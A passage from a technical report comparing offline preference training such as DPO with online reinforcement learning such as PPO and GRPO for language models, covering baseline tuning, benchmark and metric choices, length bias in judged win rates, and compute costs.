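A weak PPO baseline is the most plausible explanation for a tie when the paper itself contains evidence that PPO was underperforming. It doesn't explain ties where the online method wasn't PPO or where PPO had been seriously tuned.

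| Claim of parity or better | Condition of the online baseline | What is left of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on film reviews and Reddit summaries (Rafailov and colleagues) | PPO missed the optimum on film reviews even with the true reward | Little on film reviews, and doubtful on summaries |
| DPO on dialogue (Rafailov and colleagues) | No working PPO model | A match with best-of-128 only |
| SLiC-HF on Reddit summaries (Zhao and colleagues) | OpenAI had tuned PPO | A rough match between systems that differed in many ways |
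| RAFT on dialogue (Dong and colleagues) | PPO updated only small added matrices | A practical advantage on limited hardware |
| ReST on translation (Gulcehre and colleagues) | PPO gained less than SFT on unfiltered samples | Little |
| Plain RAFT on mathematics (Xiong and colleagues) | PPO scored below plain Reinforce on the larger model | Little, since GRPO was 4 points ahead there |
| RAFT++ on mathematics (Xiong and colleagues) | GRPO, with settings close to the software's recommendations | Most of it, for the 7-billion-parameter model |
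| DPO in Tulu 3 (Lambert and colleagues) | Some PPO tuning, but an untuned reward model | A near-tie at much lower cost |
| Best-of-2 training on Chat Arena (Tang and colleagues) | Online training with the same loss, not PPO | All of it |
| Iterative DPO on dialogue (Xu and colleagues) | Tuned PPO | Possible parity according to judges, but a lower reward |

Meta's unpublished comparison for Llama 3 can't be placed in the table. In the other cases, weak baselines undermine much of the early evidence that a fixed dataset can match PPO. RAFT++ and iterative DPO hold up better against stronger baselines, and both train on fresh answers from an updated policy. The main exceptions to this pattern are the Chat Arena and Tulu 3 results, where the offline method trained on data fixed in advance. A poorly tuned PPO can't explain the tie on Chat Arena at all.

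## How task and metric decide whether a gap appears

Ivison and colleagues found PPO less than a point ahead of DPO on average. They tuned both methods, so poorly tuned PPO can't explain the small gap. The average combines differences of several points in both directions. Whether online training seems to win, tie or lose therefore depends partly on which skills researchers test and how they score them.

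### DPO and PPO on identical preference data

Ivison and colleagues started every run from Tulu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one policy directly on the pairs with DPO. They also trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on the same pairs and used it to run PPO on the same prompts. The datasets were votes from the StackExchange forums, Chat Arena, Anthropic's dialogues, and Nectar and UltraFeedback, which language models wrote and judged. Each had 60,908 pairs except Chat Arena, which had 20,465.

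They tested the models on 11 benchmarks in six categories:

- Factuality: MMLU
- Reasoning: GSM8K and Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks
- Coding: HumanEval+ and MBPP+
- Truthfulness: TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions
- Safety: ToxiGen, which tries to elicit hateful text, and XSTest, which checks that a model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones that look similar
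- Instruction following: two versions of AlpacaEval, and IFEval

The table gives PPO's score minus DPO's, in points.

| Preference data | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | -0.2 | 0.0 | +4.0 | -2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Chat Arena | -0.2 | -1.0 | +0.5 | -2.7 | +12.1 | -1.1 | +1.2 |
| Anthropic's dialogues | -0.3 | +1.0 | +1.7 | -2.0 | -0.6 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
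| Nectar | -0.4 | +5.4 | +6.6 | -8.0 | -0.7 | -1.0 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.7 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | -0.1 | +1.6 | +1.2 |
| All five | -0.1 | +1.3 | +2.9 | -2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 | +0.7 |

PPO averaged higher than DPO on all five datasets, and Ivison and colleagues report that its lead is statistically significant. But a paper that tested fewer skills could have reached a different conclusion. Testing only coding, safety and reasoning would give PPO a lead of about 2.2 points. Testing only factuality and instruction following would give a tie, and testing only truthfulness and factuality would put DPO 1.3 points ahead.

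The size of the gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. The overall average counts each category equally, so TruthfulQA, the only benchmark in its category, has as much influence as all three instruction-following benchmarks together. Counting each benchmark equally would raise PPO's lead from 0.7 points to about 1.0.

Coding was the only category in which PPO beat DPO on every dataset. PPO's lead in safety comes entirely from Chat Arena, and on the other four datasets DPO was safer by an average of 0.2 points. Training on Chat Arena, where the volunteers seem to have preferred more toxic answers, lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. PPO scored higher because it learned less of this preference, which is good for users but isn't evidence that it optimises preferences better. Without the safety category, DPO would have led on Chat Arena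 by 0.9 points. Chat Arena was also one of the two datasets on which Tang and colleagues found smaller gaps between online and offline training.

The pattern also changed with the base model. Ivison and colleagues repeated the UltraFeedback comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3 and a reward model of the same size, and PPO led DPO by 0.8 points on average. The whole lead came from instruction following, where PPO was 5.6 points ahead. PPO was slightly behind on average across the other five categories. It trailed by 1.8 points on truthfulness, where it had led by 2.2 with the same data on the Llama 2 model.

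Improvements to PPO itself were just as uneven. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one, also trained on UltraFeedback, raised GSM8K accuracy from 53.0% to 58.0% but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. Another 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained on a broader mix of data, gave the best AlpacaEval 2 score, 31.6% against 26.1% with the 13-billion-parameter model. A chat-only test would therefore have favored it, even though it lowered GSM8K accuracy to 51.5% and the overall average to 61.8.

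PPO can also train on prompts that have no labelled answers. When Ivison and colleagues used the larger reward models and took prompts from GSM8K's training set, their best model scored 62% on GSM8K, compared with 46% for the SFT model. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to the general mix slightly lowered the overall average. A developer interested in one skill can therefore gain more from online training than a broad average suggests.

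### Judged win rates and length

AlpacaEval 2 tests a model on 805 instructions typical of chatbot users. GPT-4 Turbo compares each of the model's answers with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the score is the average estimated probability that the model's answer is better. Such judges tend to favour longer answers. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* by telling models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's answers beat its ordinary ones 22.9% of the time when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

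Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For instruction $x$, the predicted chance that the model's answer beats the baseline's is

$$\sigma\!\left(a + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta_x}{s}\right) + b\,\gamma_x\right)$$

$a$ is the model's general advantage, $\Delta_x$ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of these length differences. The parameter $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge, $\gamma_x$ describes the difficulty of the instruction, and $b$ allows difficulty to affect the model more or less than the baseline. Setting $\Delta_x$ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

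Suppose $\phi = 1$ and two models are equally good, so $a$ and $b$ are zero. An answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's wins 68% of the time. At three standard deviations, the win rate rises only to 73%, because tanh flattens out. The corrected win rate is 50% in both cases.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the different prompts ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for that increase, so it is promising but not certain. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, as one would expect if their developers had been benefiting from the length bias. Zephyr's AlpacaEval score predates the correction.

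Length bias can favour either offline or online methods in a comparison. Some offline DPO models in earlier experiments wrote answers nearly twice as long, and online training can also exploit a reward model that favours longer answers. Lanchantin and colleagues saw answers to chat prompts grow longer during online and semi-online training. They therefore chose checkpoints by length-adjusted reward and reported length-controlled win rates, but they still consider some exploitation of the reward model possible.

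Length control doesn't remove a judge's other preferences. In Ivison and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged AlpacaEval. Weakening the KL penalty let the policy follow the reward model more closely, and the AlpacaEval 2 score kept rising while GSM8K accuracy fell. A method that optimises the reward harder, as online methods often do, can thus gain on a judged benchmark by matching that judge's preferences more closely.

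The stopping point matters for the same reason. Ivison and colleagues extended their best PPO run from one epoch to three. AlpacaEval 2 improved throughout, GSM8K peaked after one epoch, IFEval peaked after half an epoch, and MMLU barely changed. Whether an offline model beat this run would therefore depend on when the run was stopped.

### IFEval, exact matches and repeated attempts

IFEval doesn't need a judge because a program can check its constraints, such as "write in more than 400 words". Ivison and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it meets every constraint in the prompt, after some clean-up of the text. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, would pass about 73% of prompts with three constraints. IFEval does not measure the quality of the writing, so it tests a different skill from AlpacaEval even though both are classed as "instruction following".

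PPO seems to do better than DPO on AlpacaEval, which measures judged quality, but worse on IFEval, which measures how well a model obeys exact constraints. PPO beat DPO by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and also tended to do better on the original AlpacaEval. But its lead across all three instruction-following benchmarks was only 0.1 points, so a deficit of about 3 points or more on IFEval must have nearly cancelled those gains. That would agree with Meta's Llama 3 paper, which reports that DPO performed better than PPO, especially on instruction-following benchmarks such as IFEval.

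Mathematics benchmarks usually compare the final answer with a reference answer. This removes the judge's preferences from the score, but a program first has to find the answer in the text. If the program is strict about format, it marks correct answers in the wrong format as failures, so training can raise the score without improving the model's mathematics.

Researchers also differ in how many attempts they allow. Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the chance that one answer is correct, while pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is. If one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, and another solves every problem on 20% of its attempts, the first leads on pass@1 by 50% to 20%, but the second leads on pass@10 by 89% to 50%.

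This distinction affects how to read PPO's lead in coding. Ivison and colleagues measured coding by pass@10, so PPO's 2.9-point lead is in how often at least one of ten attempts produces a working program. Xu and colleagues also allowed several attempts in their code comparisons with tuned PPO. Neither result shows how large the gap is for a user who asks once. By contrast, GRPO in Chaudhry's experiment made single attempts much more reliable but did not increase the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

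### A spread of 19 points that vanished on another test

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared algorithms by training Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Instruct models on GSM8K problems in a shared software framework, OXRL. SFT trained on the reference solutions, and the preference methods trained on pairs the model had generated. SGRPO, an online version of GRPO, sampled four new answers per problem. KTO, an offline method, learns from answers labelled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

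| Method | Online or offline | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | Online | 58.0 | 26.6 |
| SFT | Offline | 54.4 | 27.0 |
| KTO | Offline | 51.2 | 26.6 |
| DPO | Offline | 49.1 | 26.5 |
| SimPO | Offline | 38.7 | 26.7 |

On GSM8K, the best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart. On MATH, which has harder problems, the gap was 0.54 points, and SGRPO, the online method, ranked fourth. The GSM8K result favours online training, but the size of the advantage depends on the offline method. SGRPO led SFT by 3.6 points and DPO by 8.9. The offline methods differed from one another by up to 15.7 points, so they account for most of the 19.3-point spread.

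Li attributes the contrast between the two benchmarks largely to answer format, and format clearly distorted some of the scores. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under a strict rule for finding the answer and 62.9% under a flexible one. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% under the strict rule, although it is unlikely to be better at math than the larger model.

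At 1.5 billion parameters, however, the strict and flexible scores of the trained offline models differed by at most 1.4 points, so the format of the final answer can't explain much of the spread among offline methods at that size. A simpler reason for the contrast is that the models trained on GSM8K problems but not on MATH problems. Average scores on three tests of general knowledge and common sense also differed by at most 0.47 points.

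In Li's most striking result, SimPO rose from last place to first at 7 billion parameters, with 85.8%, ahead of DPO at 83.9% and SFT at 76.4%. Only the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter experiments included an online method, so this result is not evidence about online training. The ranking of the offline methods also depends on the scoring rule. Under flexible matching, DPO came first with 85.0% and SimPO fell to fourth with 81.0%.

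Training on one task can also lower performance on another. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4% to 35.0%, while online DPO on mathematics raised it. Testing the chat model on mathematics would make online training look harmful, when the cause may be the choice of training prompts and reward.

### Is checking easier than writing?

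*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why online RLHF usually does better than offline methods such as DPO. A reward model trained on preference pairs can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs do, and sampling new answers adds none. The paper proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if optimisation is exact, the policy and the reward model can represent the same reward functions, and the best policy is among those the model can represent.

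They suggest that it does so on tasks where judging an answer is simpler than producing one. Judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while producing one requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. A network can learn the simple checking rule from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then only has to search policies that are optimal under simple rules, whereas DPO has to search a larger set with the same data.

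Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation on Reddit summaries with Pythia models, using the DPO loss and the same settings throughout. In their "online DPO", a policy writes 25 summaries of each post, and a reward model picks the best and worst as a new pair. When the SFT model writes the summaries, the training is still offline by this report's definitions, though the data is on-policy. Starting from a DPO-trained model instead makes it a second round of iterative DPO. Both versions beat DPO trained on the original pairs, as judged by GPT-4o, even though the reward model was trained on the same pairs.

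Several rival explanations for the gap did poorly. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO hardly improved the result, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. Both arms used the same penalty for drifting, so a difference in penalty can't explain the gap. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at choosing the best of $n$ summaries as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. This suggests that summaries are easy to check, which supports the paper's own explanation.

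But answers are harder to check on some tasks than on others. Ivison and colleagues used reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from the same SFT model. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters raised the original AlpacaEval score only from 91.6% to 92.6%, but raised GSM8K from 60.5% to 67.0% and HumanEval+ from 29.3% to 37.2%. A small reward model is therefore nearly sufficient for checking chat answers but not mathematics or code, where a program that compares answers with the correct one or runs tests would be a much better checker.

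Ease of checking alone doesn't explain the gap between online and offline methods. If it did, PPO with a small learned reward model should gain most in chat and least in reasoning and code. PPO did lead on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, but it also led consistently in coding. Lanchantin and colleagues measured a gap even though their offline and online arms used the same verifier for mathematics and the same reward model for chat. The online arm differed in applying them to answers from the updated policy.

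### Style against reasoning

Perhaps a fixed dataset is enough to teach style, while reasoning requires training on the model's own attempts. Ivison and colleagues provide some support for this. When they trained models with DPO on 14 preference datasets, instruction following and truthfulness improved most, by more than 8 points. They conclude that public preference data mostly teach chat skills and style. PPO improved on DPO most in coding, safety and reasoning.

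Some of the gain in reasoning may come from a change of style. PPO models were far more likely than DPO models to write out their steps on mathematics and reasoning problems, even without examples showing them how. This habit can raise a policy's score even if the policy has learned no new mathematics, and a policy could also learn it from a fixed dataset of worked solutions.

Lanchantin and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the explanation, which predicts a larger gap on math than on chat. They found that offline DPO trailed online DPO by 5 points on Math500 but by 30 on AlpacaEval. OLMo 3 is another counterexample, since offline DPO on reasoning chains roughly matched online training on hard math and coding problems, though the offline data came from a strong teacher. The content of the offline data seems to matter more than whether the task is chat or reasoning.

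### Room for improvement

Points on different benchmarks aren't comparable, because training changes some scores much more than others. So the table shows the gap in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments relative to the total improvement from online DPO. Arena-Hard is another benchmark on which a language model judges answers to users' requests.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Gap in points | Share of the online gain achieved offline |
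|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 5.0 | 56% |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 3.2 | 44% |
| AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 as judge | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 29.9 | 46% |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | 27.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 12.2 | 46% |

The gap varies from 3 to 30 points, but offline training achieved roughly half of the online improvement on every benchmark. These shares are imprecise, especially on Math500, where each score has a standard error of more than a point. Still, the apparent difference between chat and mathematics in this study comes mostly from how far the scores could move, so a 3-point gap on a benchmark where scores change little may reflect as large a disadvantage as a 30-point gap on one where they change a lot.

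A model can also be too weak for online training to help. At 0.5 billion parameters, Li's online method scored 32.5% on GSM8K, while SFT and DPO both scored 34.0%. At 1.5 billion, the online method scored higher than both. Li suggests that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from. Before this training, the smaller model scored 19.6% and the larger 31.2%. A model learns nothing from a problem when all four of its sampled answers are wrong, which would happen on 42% of problems for the smaller model and 22% for the larger if all problems were equally hard.

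### Telling a tie from a blunt measurement

A tie is informative only if the test would have revealed a real difference. MMLU fails this requirement for preference training. Across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried with DPO, factuality, measured by MMLU, stayed between 54.7 and 55.7, while safety ranged from 58.1 to 93.1. Since MMLU scores can stay nearly constant while safety varies this much, equal MMLU scores for an online and an offline model are almost no evidence that the two are similar.

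The 0.54-point spread on MATH is similarly uninformative. With 5,000 problems and an accuracy of 27%, the standard error of a single score is about 0.6 points, so the ranking of Li's five methods could easily be due to chance. None of these methods gained a large advantage on MATH by training on GSM8K, but online and offline training might still differ on MATH if the models trained on it.

An average can also hide large differences. On Nectar, DPO scored 58.4 overall and PPO scored 58.7, but PPO was 6.6 points ahead in coding and 8.0 behind in truthfulness.

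Random variation between training runs is harder to notice. Li found that a data loader bug had given the offline runs their examples in the same order regardless of the random seed, so their results appeared not to vary. Fixing the bug lowered DPO's GSM8K score at 1.5 billion parameters from 51.2% to an average of 49.1%, and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%.

Even with five runs per method, some of Li's conclusions are too strong. None of the 19 alternatives to the standard DPO loss was significantly better after a correction for multiple comparisons, but this doesn't establish that the losses are equally good. One alternative, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than standard DPO on average. Standard DPO varied by about 2.3 points from run to run, and if an alternative varied as much, only a lead of roughly 6 points would have passed the corrected threshold.

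A tie between two methods is convincing when the test separates other methods. On NuminaMath, where offline DPO scored clearly lower, Lanchantin and colleagues got 39.3% with DPO that refreshed its answers every 100 updates and 39.6% with fully online DPO. Tang and colleagues found that offline and online methods tied on Chat Arena. That result passes a similar check, because the same scoring method showed clear differences on summarisation and helpfulness.

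## Comparisons at equal compute

Two methods can reach the same score with very different amounts of compute. In Tulu 3, PPO scored slightly below DPO after using about 14 times as much machine time. Unequal compute is therefore another possible explanation for parity, besides weak PPO baselines and the choice of task. It can also make an offline method look worse than it would with as much compute as the online method.

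### What researchers can hold equal

No single quantity measures all the resources used in training, and equalising one usually leaves the others unequal. In the table, an optimiser step is one update of the weights, FLOPs are floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic of a neural network), and GPU-hours are the number of graphics cards multiplied by the hours they run.

| Held equal | What can still differ | Which side usually benefits |
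|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Answers per prompt, passes over the data | Online, which can draw new answers on every pass |
| Human labels | How many new answers a reward model scores | Online |
| Rollouts | Passes over stored answers | Offline and filtering methods, which can reuse each answer |
| Training tokens | Sampling and scoring | Online, because generation doesn't count |
| Optimiser steps | Answers per step, sampling and scoring | Online |
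| FLOPs | Idle hardware, slow generation | Online, relative to GPU-hours |
| GPU-hours | Quality of the software, type of GPU | Offline |
| KL divergence | All computing | Whichever method gains more reward for the same drift |

Tang and colleagues matched online and offline methods on judgements and KL divergence but not on compute. Meta considered compute when it chose DPO over PPO for Llama 3, and both groups could be right for their own budgets.

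### A cost example

By a common rule of thumb, running a model with $N$ parameters takes $2N$ FLOPs per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Training uses about $6N$ per token, because it also involves working out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model. Suppose every answer has $L$ tokens.

DPO trains on two answers per pair, and the reference model also has to process both. RFT with eight samples generates all eight but trains only on those it keeps, here half of them. GRPO with eight samples generates all eight, runs the reference model on them and trains on all of them:

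$$C_{\mathrm{DPO}} = 2 \cdot 6NL + 2 \cdot 2NL = 16NL$$

$$C_{\mathrm{RFT}} = 8 \cdot 2NL + 4 \cdot 6NL = 40NL$$

$$C_{\mathrm{GRPO}} = 8 \cdot 2NL + 8 \cdot 2NL + 8 \cdot 6NL = 80NL$$

For a model with 8 billion parameters and 500-token answers, DPO takes 64 trillion FLOPs per prompt, RFT takes 160 trillion and GRPO takes 320 trillion. At equal FLOPs, a developer could train on five DPO pairs for every GRPO prompt.

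The example assumes that the reference model is the same size as the policy, that each answer enters training once, and that the verifier uses no compute. It also leaves out prompt tokens and the extra compute for attention, which grows with text length. GRPO without a KL penalty needs no reference pass, so its total compute is $64NL$.

### What the example leaves out

If a reward model of the policy's size replaces the verifier, scoring eight answers adds $16NL$. RFT then costs $56NL$ and GRPO $96NL$.

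The figure for DPO assumes that the pair already exists. If the developer samples eight answers from the starting model, scores them with that reward model and pairs the best with the worst, making the pair takes $32NL$ operations, twice as many as training on it. The total of $48NL$ is what online DPO requires for one prompt with the same number of samples, so going offline saves no compute on the first pass over such data.

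The saving comes from reuse. On later passes, offline DPO doesn't have to generate or score anything, and it can store the reference model's probabilities. After $k$ passes, the cost per prompt is

$$C_{\mathrm{offline}} = (36 + 12k)\,NL, \qquad C_{\mathrm{online}} = 48k\,NL$$

Three passes require $72NL$ of compute offline and $144NL$ online. Trying ten settings, with one pass each, requires $156NL$ offline and $480NL$ online. This helps explain why DPO suits teams that run many experiments, even when it would save little compute on a single run.

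Generating answers with larger models takes more compute. If four models ten times the policy's size each answer a prompt, as might happen in a pipeline like UltraFeedback's, generation takes $80NL$ FLOPs, the same as GRPO's total for one visit to that prompt. Judging the answers takes more compute still. Developers who download a public dataset use none of this compute themselves, but the dataset's creators had to use it.

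Repeated passes can also make filtering use a lot of compute. RFT with four kept answers and eight epochs needs $208NL$ compute per prompt. In Chaudhry's matched-rollout experiment, RFT on the easy prompts processed 47.2 million training tokens, while GRPO processed 12.4 million. RFT therefore probably used more than twice as much compute as GRPO, yet it performed worse.

FLOPs understate how long generation takes. To produce a token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory, which is 16 gigabytes for 8 billion parameters at two bytes each. If the GPU can read 3 terabytes and perform 1,000 trillion operations each second, reading the weights takes about 5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token of one answer takes 0.016 milliseconds. Generating around 330 answers together would make the two times equal, since the answers can share each reading of the weights, but answers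 finish at different times and the last few leave most of the hardware idle. Training largely avoids the problem because it processes all of an answer's tokens at once.

Generation speed also depends on software. Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Asynchronous RLHF* that vLLM, a library built for generation, generated text from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times faster than a popular training library did, and that the gap grew with model size.

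If generation used the hardware a tenth as efficiently as training does, it would take about 71% of GRPO's time, even though it accounts for only 20% of the arithmetic ($16NL$ of $80NL$). GRPO would then take 14 times as long as DPO on an existing pair, instead of five times.

### Offline and online DPO after equal steps

Lanchantin and colleagues ran one of the cleanest comparisons of offline and online training, but they did not equalise compute. Within each task, offline and online DPO had the same learning rate, $\beta$ and batch size. Every experiment used 32 GPUs for training and at least eight more for generating answers, but the paper does not report GPU-hours or FLOPs for each arm.

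For open-ended instructions, Lanchantin and colleagues trained on 1,000 prompts for 1,500 steps, with 32 prompts per step, which is 48 passes over the prompts. If the offline run stored one pair per prompt, it could have seen the same 1,000 pairs up to 48 times, while the online run had new pairs on every pass. They picked the best checkpoint on held-out prompts, so the offline model may come from well before the end of training.

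The reward model was the same size as the policy, so the compute formula applies fairly directly. With eight samples per prompt, 48 passes would take $612NL$ operations offline and $2{,}304NL$ online. By this estimate, offline DPO achieved 46% of the online gain on AlpacaEval with about a quarter of the compute. An equal-compute test would have to shorten the online run, or give the offline run more prompts from the million conversations in the source dataset.

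More prompts might have helped offline DPO, but repetition can't be the main reason it fell behind. The mathematics experiments used about 260,000 problems, and offline DPO still gained only about half as much as online training.

Online DPO and GRPO performed similarly on mathematics. On chat, online DPO led by 83.1% to 75.2% on AlpacaEval with GPT-4 as the judge, and GRPO led by 54.3 to 50.4 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. DPO trains on only two of the answers it samples, so with eight samples and a verifier it uses $32NL$ of compute per prompt, 40% of what GRPO uses. If Lanchantin and colleagues sampled the same number of answers for both methods, online DPO was more efficient for mathematics. This advantage comes from the loss, not from training offline.

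They also varied GRPO's number of samples per prompt. Offline DPO scored 53.7% on Math500 and 36.4% on NuminaMath.

| GRPO samples per prompt | Cost per prompt in the example | Math500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $40NL$ | 55.7 | 37.7 |
| 8 | $80NL$ | 58.1 | 38.8 |
| 12 | $120NL$ | 57.6 | 38.4 |

Reducing the number of samples from eight to four cut GRPO's lead over offline DPO roughly in half on both tests, while increasing it from eight to twelve did not widen the lead. With four samples, GRPO's 2.0-point lead on Math500 is within the noise, so a researcher limited to fewer samples could have reported near parity.

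### Asynchronous training

Much of the GPU time in online training goes to waiting. In ordinary synchronous training, the policy generates a batch, learns from it and only then generates the next. Some GPUs sit idle while others work, unless the developer generates text with the training software, which is slower at it. Noukhovitch and colleagues ran generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. The policy then learns from answers generated by a slightly older version of itself, so training remains online but is no longer strictly on-policy.

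To find out how much this staleness hurts, they trained Pythia models with 410 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts. A 6.7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preferences and scored the results. Every run used about 130,000 samples in 256 updates, but the policy generated answers for $N$ updates at a time, and $N$ varied between runs. With $N = 1$, every update used fresh answers, while with $N = 64$ the policy generated new answers only four times during the run.

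The verdict depended on the budget:

- At equal numbers of samples, PPO's win rate was highest with $N = 1$ and fell as $N$ grew, although $N = 2$ did almost as well.
- At equal KL divergence, all values of $N$ lay on roughly the same curve. Staleness slowed the policy's progress along that curve without changing the trade between win rate and drift.
- At equal time, a small delay was worth accepting because it allowed generation and training to overlap.

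In the last case, asynchronous training of a 2.8-billion-parameter model matched the synchronous win rate while running about 25% faster. With further changes to the balance between generation and training, it ran about 250% faster and nearly matched the original performance. On other tasks, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot trained about 40% faster with equal results according to GPT-4, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached the same accuracy on GSM8K about 68% faster.

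PPO did best with fresh answers, but both PPO and RLOO lost much of their performance as $N$ rose and the answers got older. Online DPO was the most robust, and at $N = 64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. SFT on the better of two answers also deteriorated, which counts against filtering on old samples. Since it draws two answers per prompt, as online DPO does, the second sample can't explain DPO's robustness. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that the contrast between a good and a bad answer does. Larger policies were also more robust to old answers, but larger reward models didn't help.

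Asynchronous training weakens one argument for offline methods, which is that online training leaves GPUs idle. It keeps most of the benefit of online training and reduces the idle time. GPU-hour comparisons that used synchronous software may therefore overstate the compute that online training needs.

Later work has tried to tolerate longer delays. *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) compared on-policy and off-policy GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, each for one epoch of about 24 hours on a single machine. Both raised Math500 accuracy from 83% to about 87%. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports an off-policy method that equalled or beat GRPO on competition mathematics and code while needing fewer samples.

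Long delays are still risky with standard losses. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few old answers with very large probability ratios can dominate the updates in REINFORCE and GRPO. Lowering the learning rate when this happens and choosing a baseline that reduces noise kept training stable with answers up to 128 steps old. All these methods still collect new answers as the policy improves, so their success is evidence for reusing samples but not for using a dataset fixed before training.

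### GPU-hours at two model sizes

Li published each run's score along with the hours it took. SFT and DPO each used one H100 GPU, and SGRPO, the online method, used two.

| Model | Method | GSM8K | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | SFT | 34.0 | 4 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | DPO | 34.0 | 4 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | SGRPO | 32.5 | 183 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | SFT | 54.4 | 14 | 0.23 |
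| 1.5 billion parameters | DPO | 49.1 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | SGRPO | 58.0 | 84 | 2.8 |

For the smaller model, the online run took almost 90 times as many GPU-hours and scored slightly lower. For the larger one, it scored higher than SFT but took about 12 times as many GPU-hours. Li didn't give SFT or DPO the other 2.5 GPU-hours, for example by sampling more pairs or training on more problems, so the result doesn't establish which method would score higher at equal GPU-hours.

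These hours also depend heavily on software and settings. The online run took more than twice as long with the smaller model, although that model uses about a third as much arithmetic per token. SFT took 14 minutes at 1.5 billion parameters and 12 minutes at 3 billion. Differences in answer length may explain some of the online times, but a ratio of training times from this table wouldn't apply at another laboratory.

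The budget also omits the cost of data. The models generated the DPO pairs, but Li lists no GPU-hours for that work. SFT needed worked solutions written by people, while SGRPO needed only the final answers. For a new set of problems, writing thousands of solutions could easily cost more than 2.8 GPU-hours at Li's estimate of $3 per GPU-hour.

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark. Li describes it as a comparison of 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs at one model size. Split evenly, that would be about 200 runs per algorithm, enough to reduce the risk of judging a method by one poor setting. But 200 online runs take far more compute than 200 offline ones, so giving each method the same number of runs equalises tuning effort but not compute. And with only one model size, the benchmark can't be used to detect a reversal like the one Li found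 between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters.

### OffSeeker and the cost of agent rollouts

Offline training has the largest potential advantage when rollouts are slow or expensive. A "deep research" agent, for example, answers a question by searching the web, opening pages, running code and reasoning about the results, often for dozens of steps. Each rollout takes minutes and may incur search fees, and an online run has to repeat this process for every new sample.

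In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that strong research agents don't need online training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 successful trajectories (complete records of an agent's reasoning and actions) collected with stronger models. The fine-tuned model then attempted each additional task several times, and a language model scored the attempts. They paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 DPO pairs after filtering. Because the attempts came from the fine-tuned model itself, the pairs were close to on-policy when DPO began.

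The table compares OffSeeker with agents trained by online reinforcement learning, using figures that Zhou and colleagues collected. GAIA has questions that need several tools, the two BrowseComp benchmarks have questions about facts that are hard to find online, and HLE has expert-level exam questions. XBench and WebWalkerQA also test web research.

| Agent | Last stage | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
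|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | SFT | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker-8B | DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Online RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepDive-9B | SFT | | 15.7 | 5.6 | | 35.0 | |
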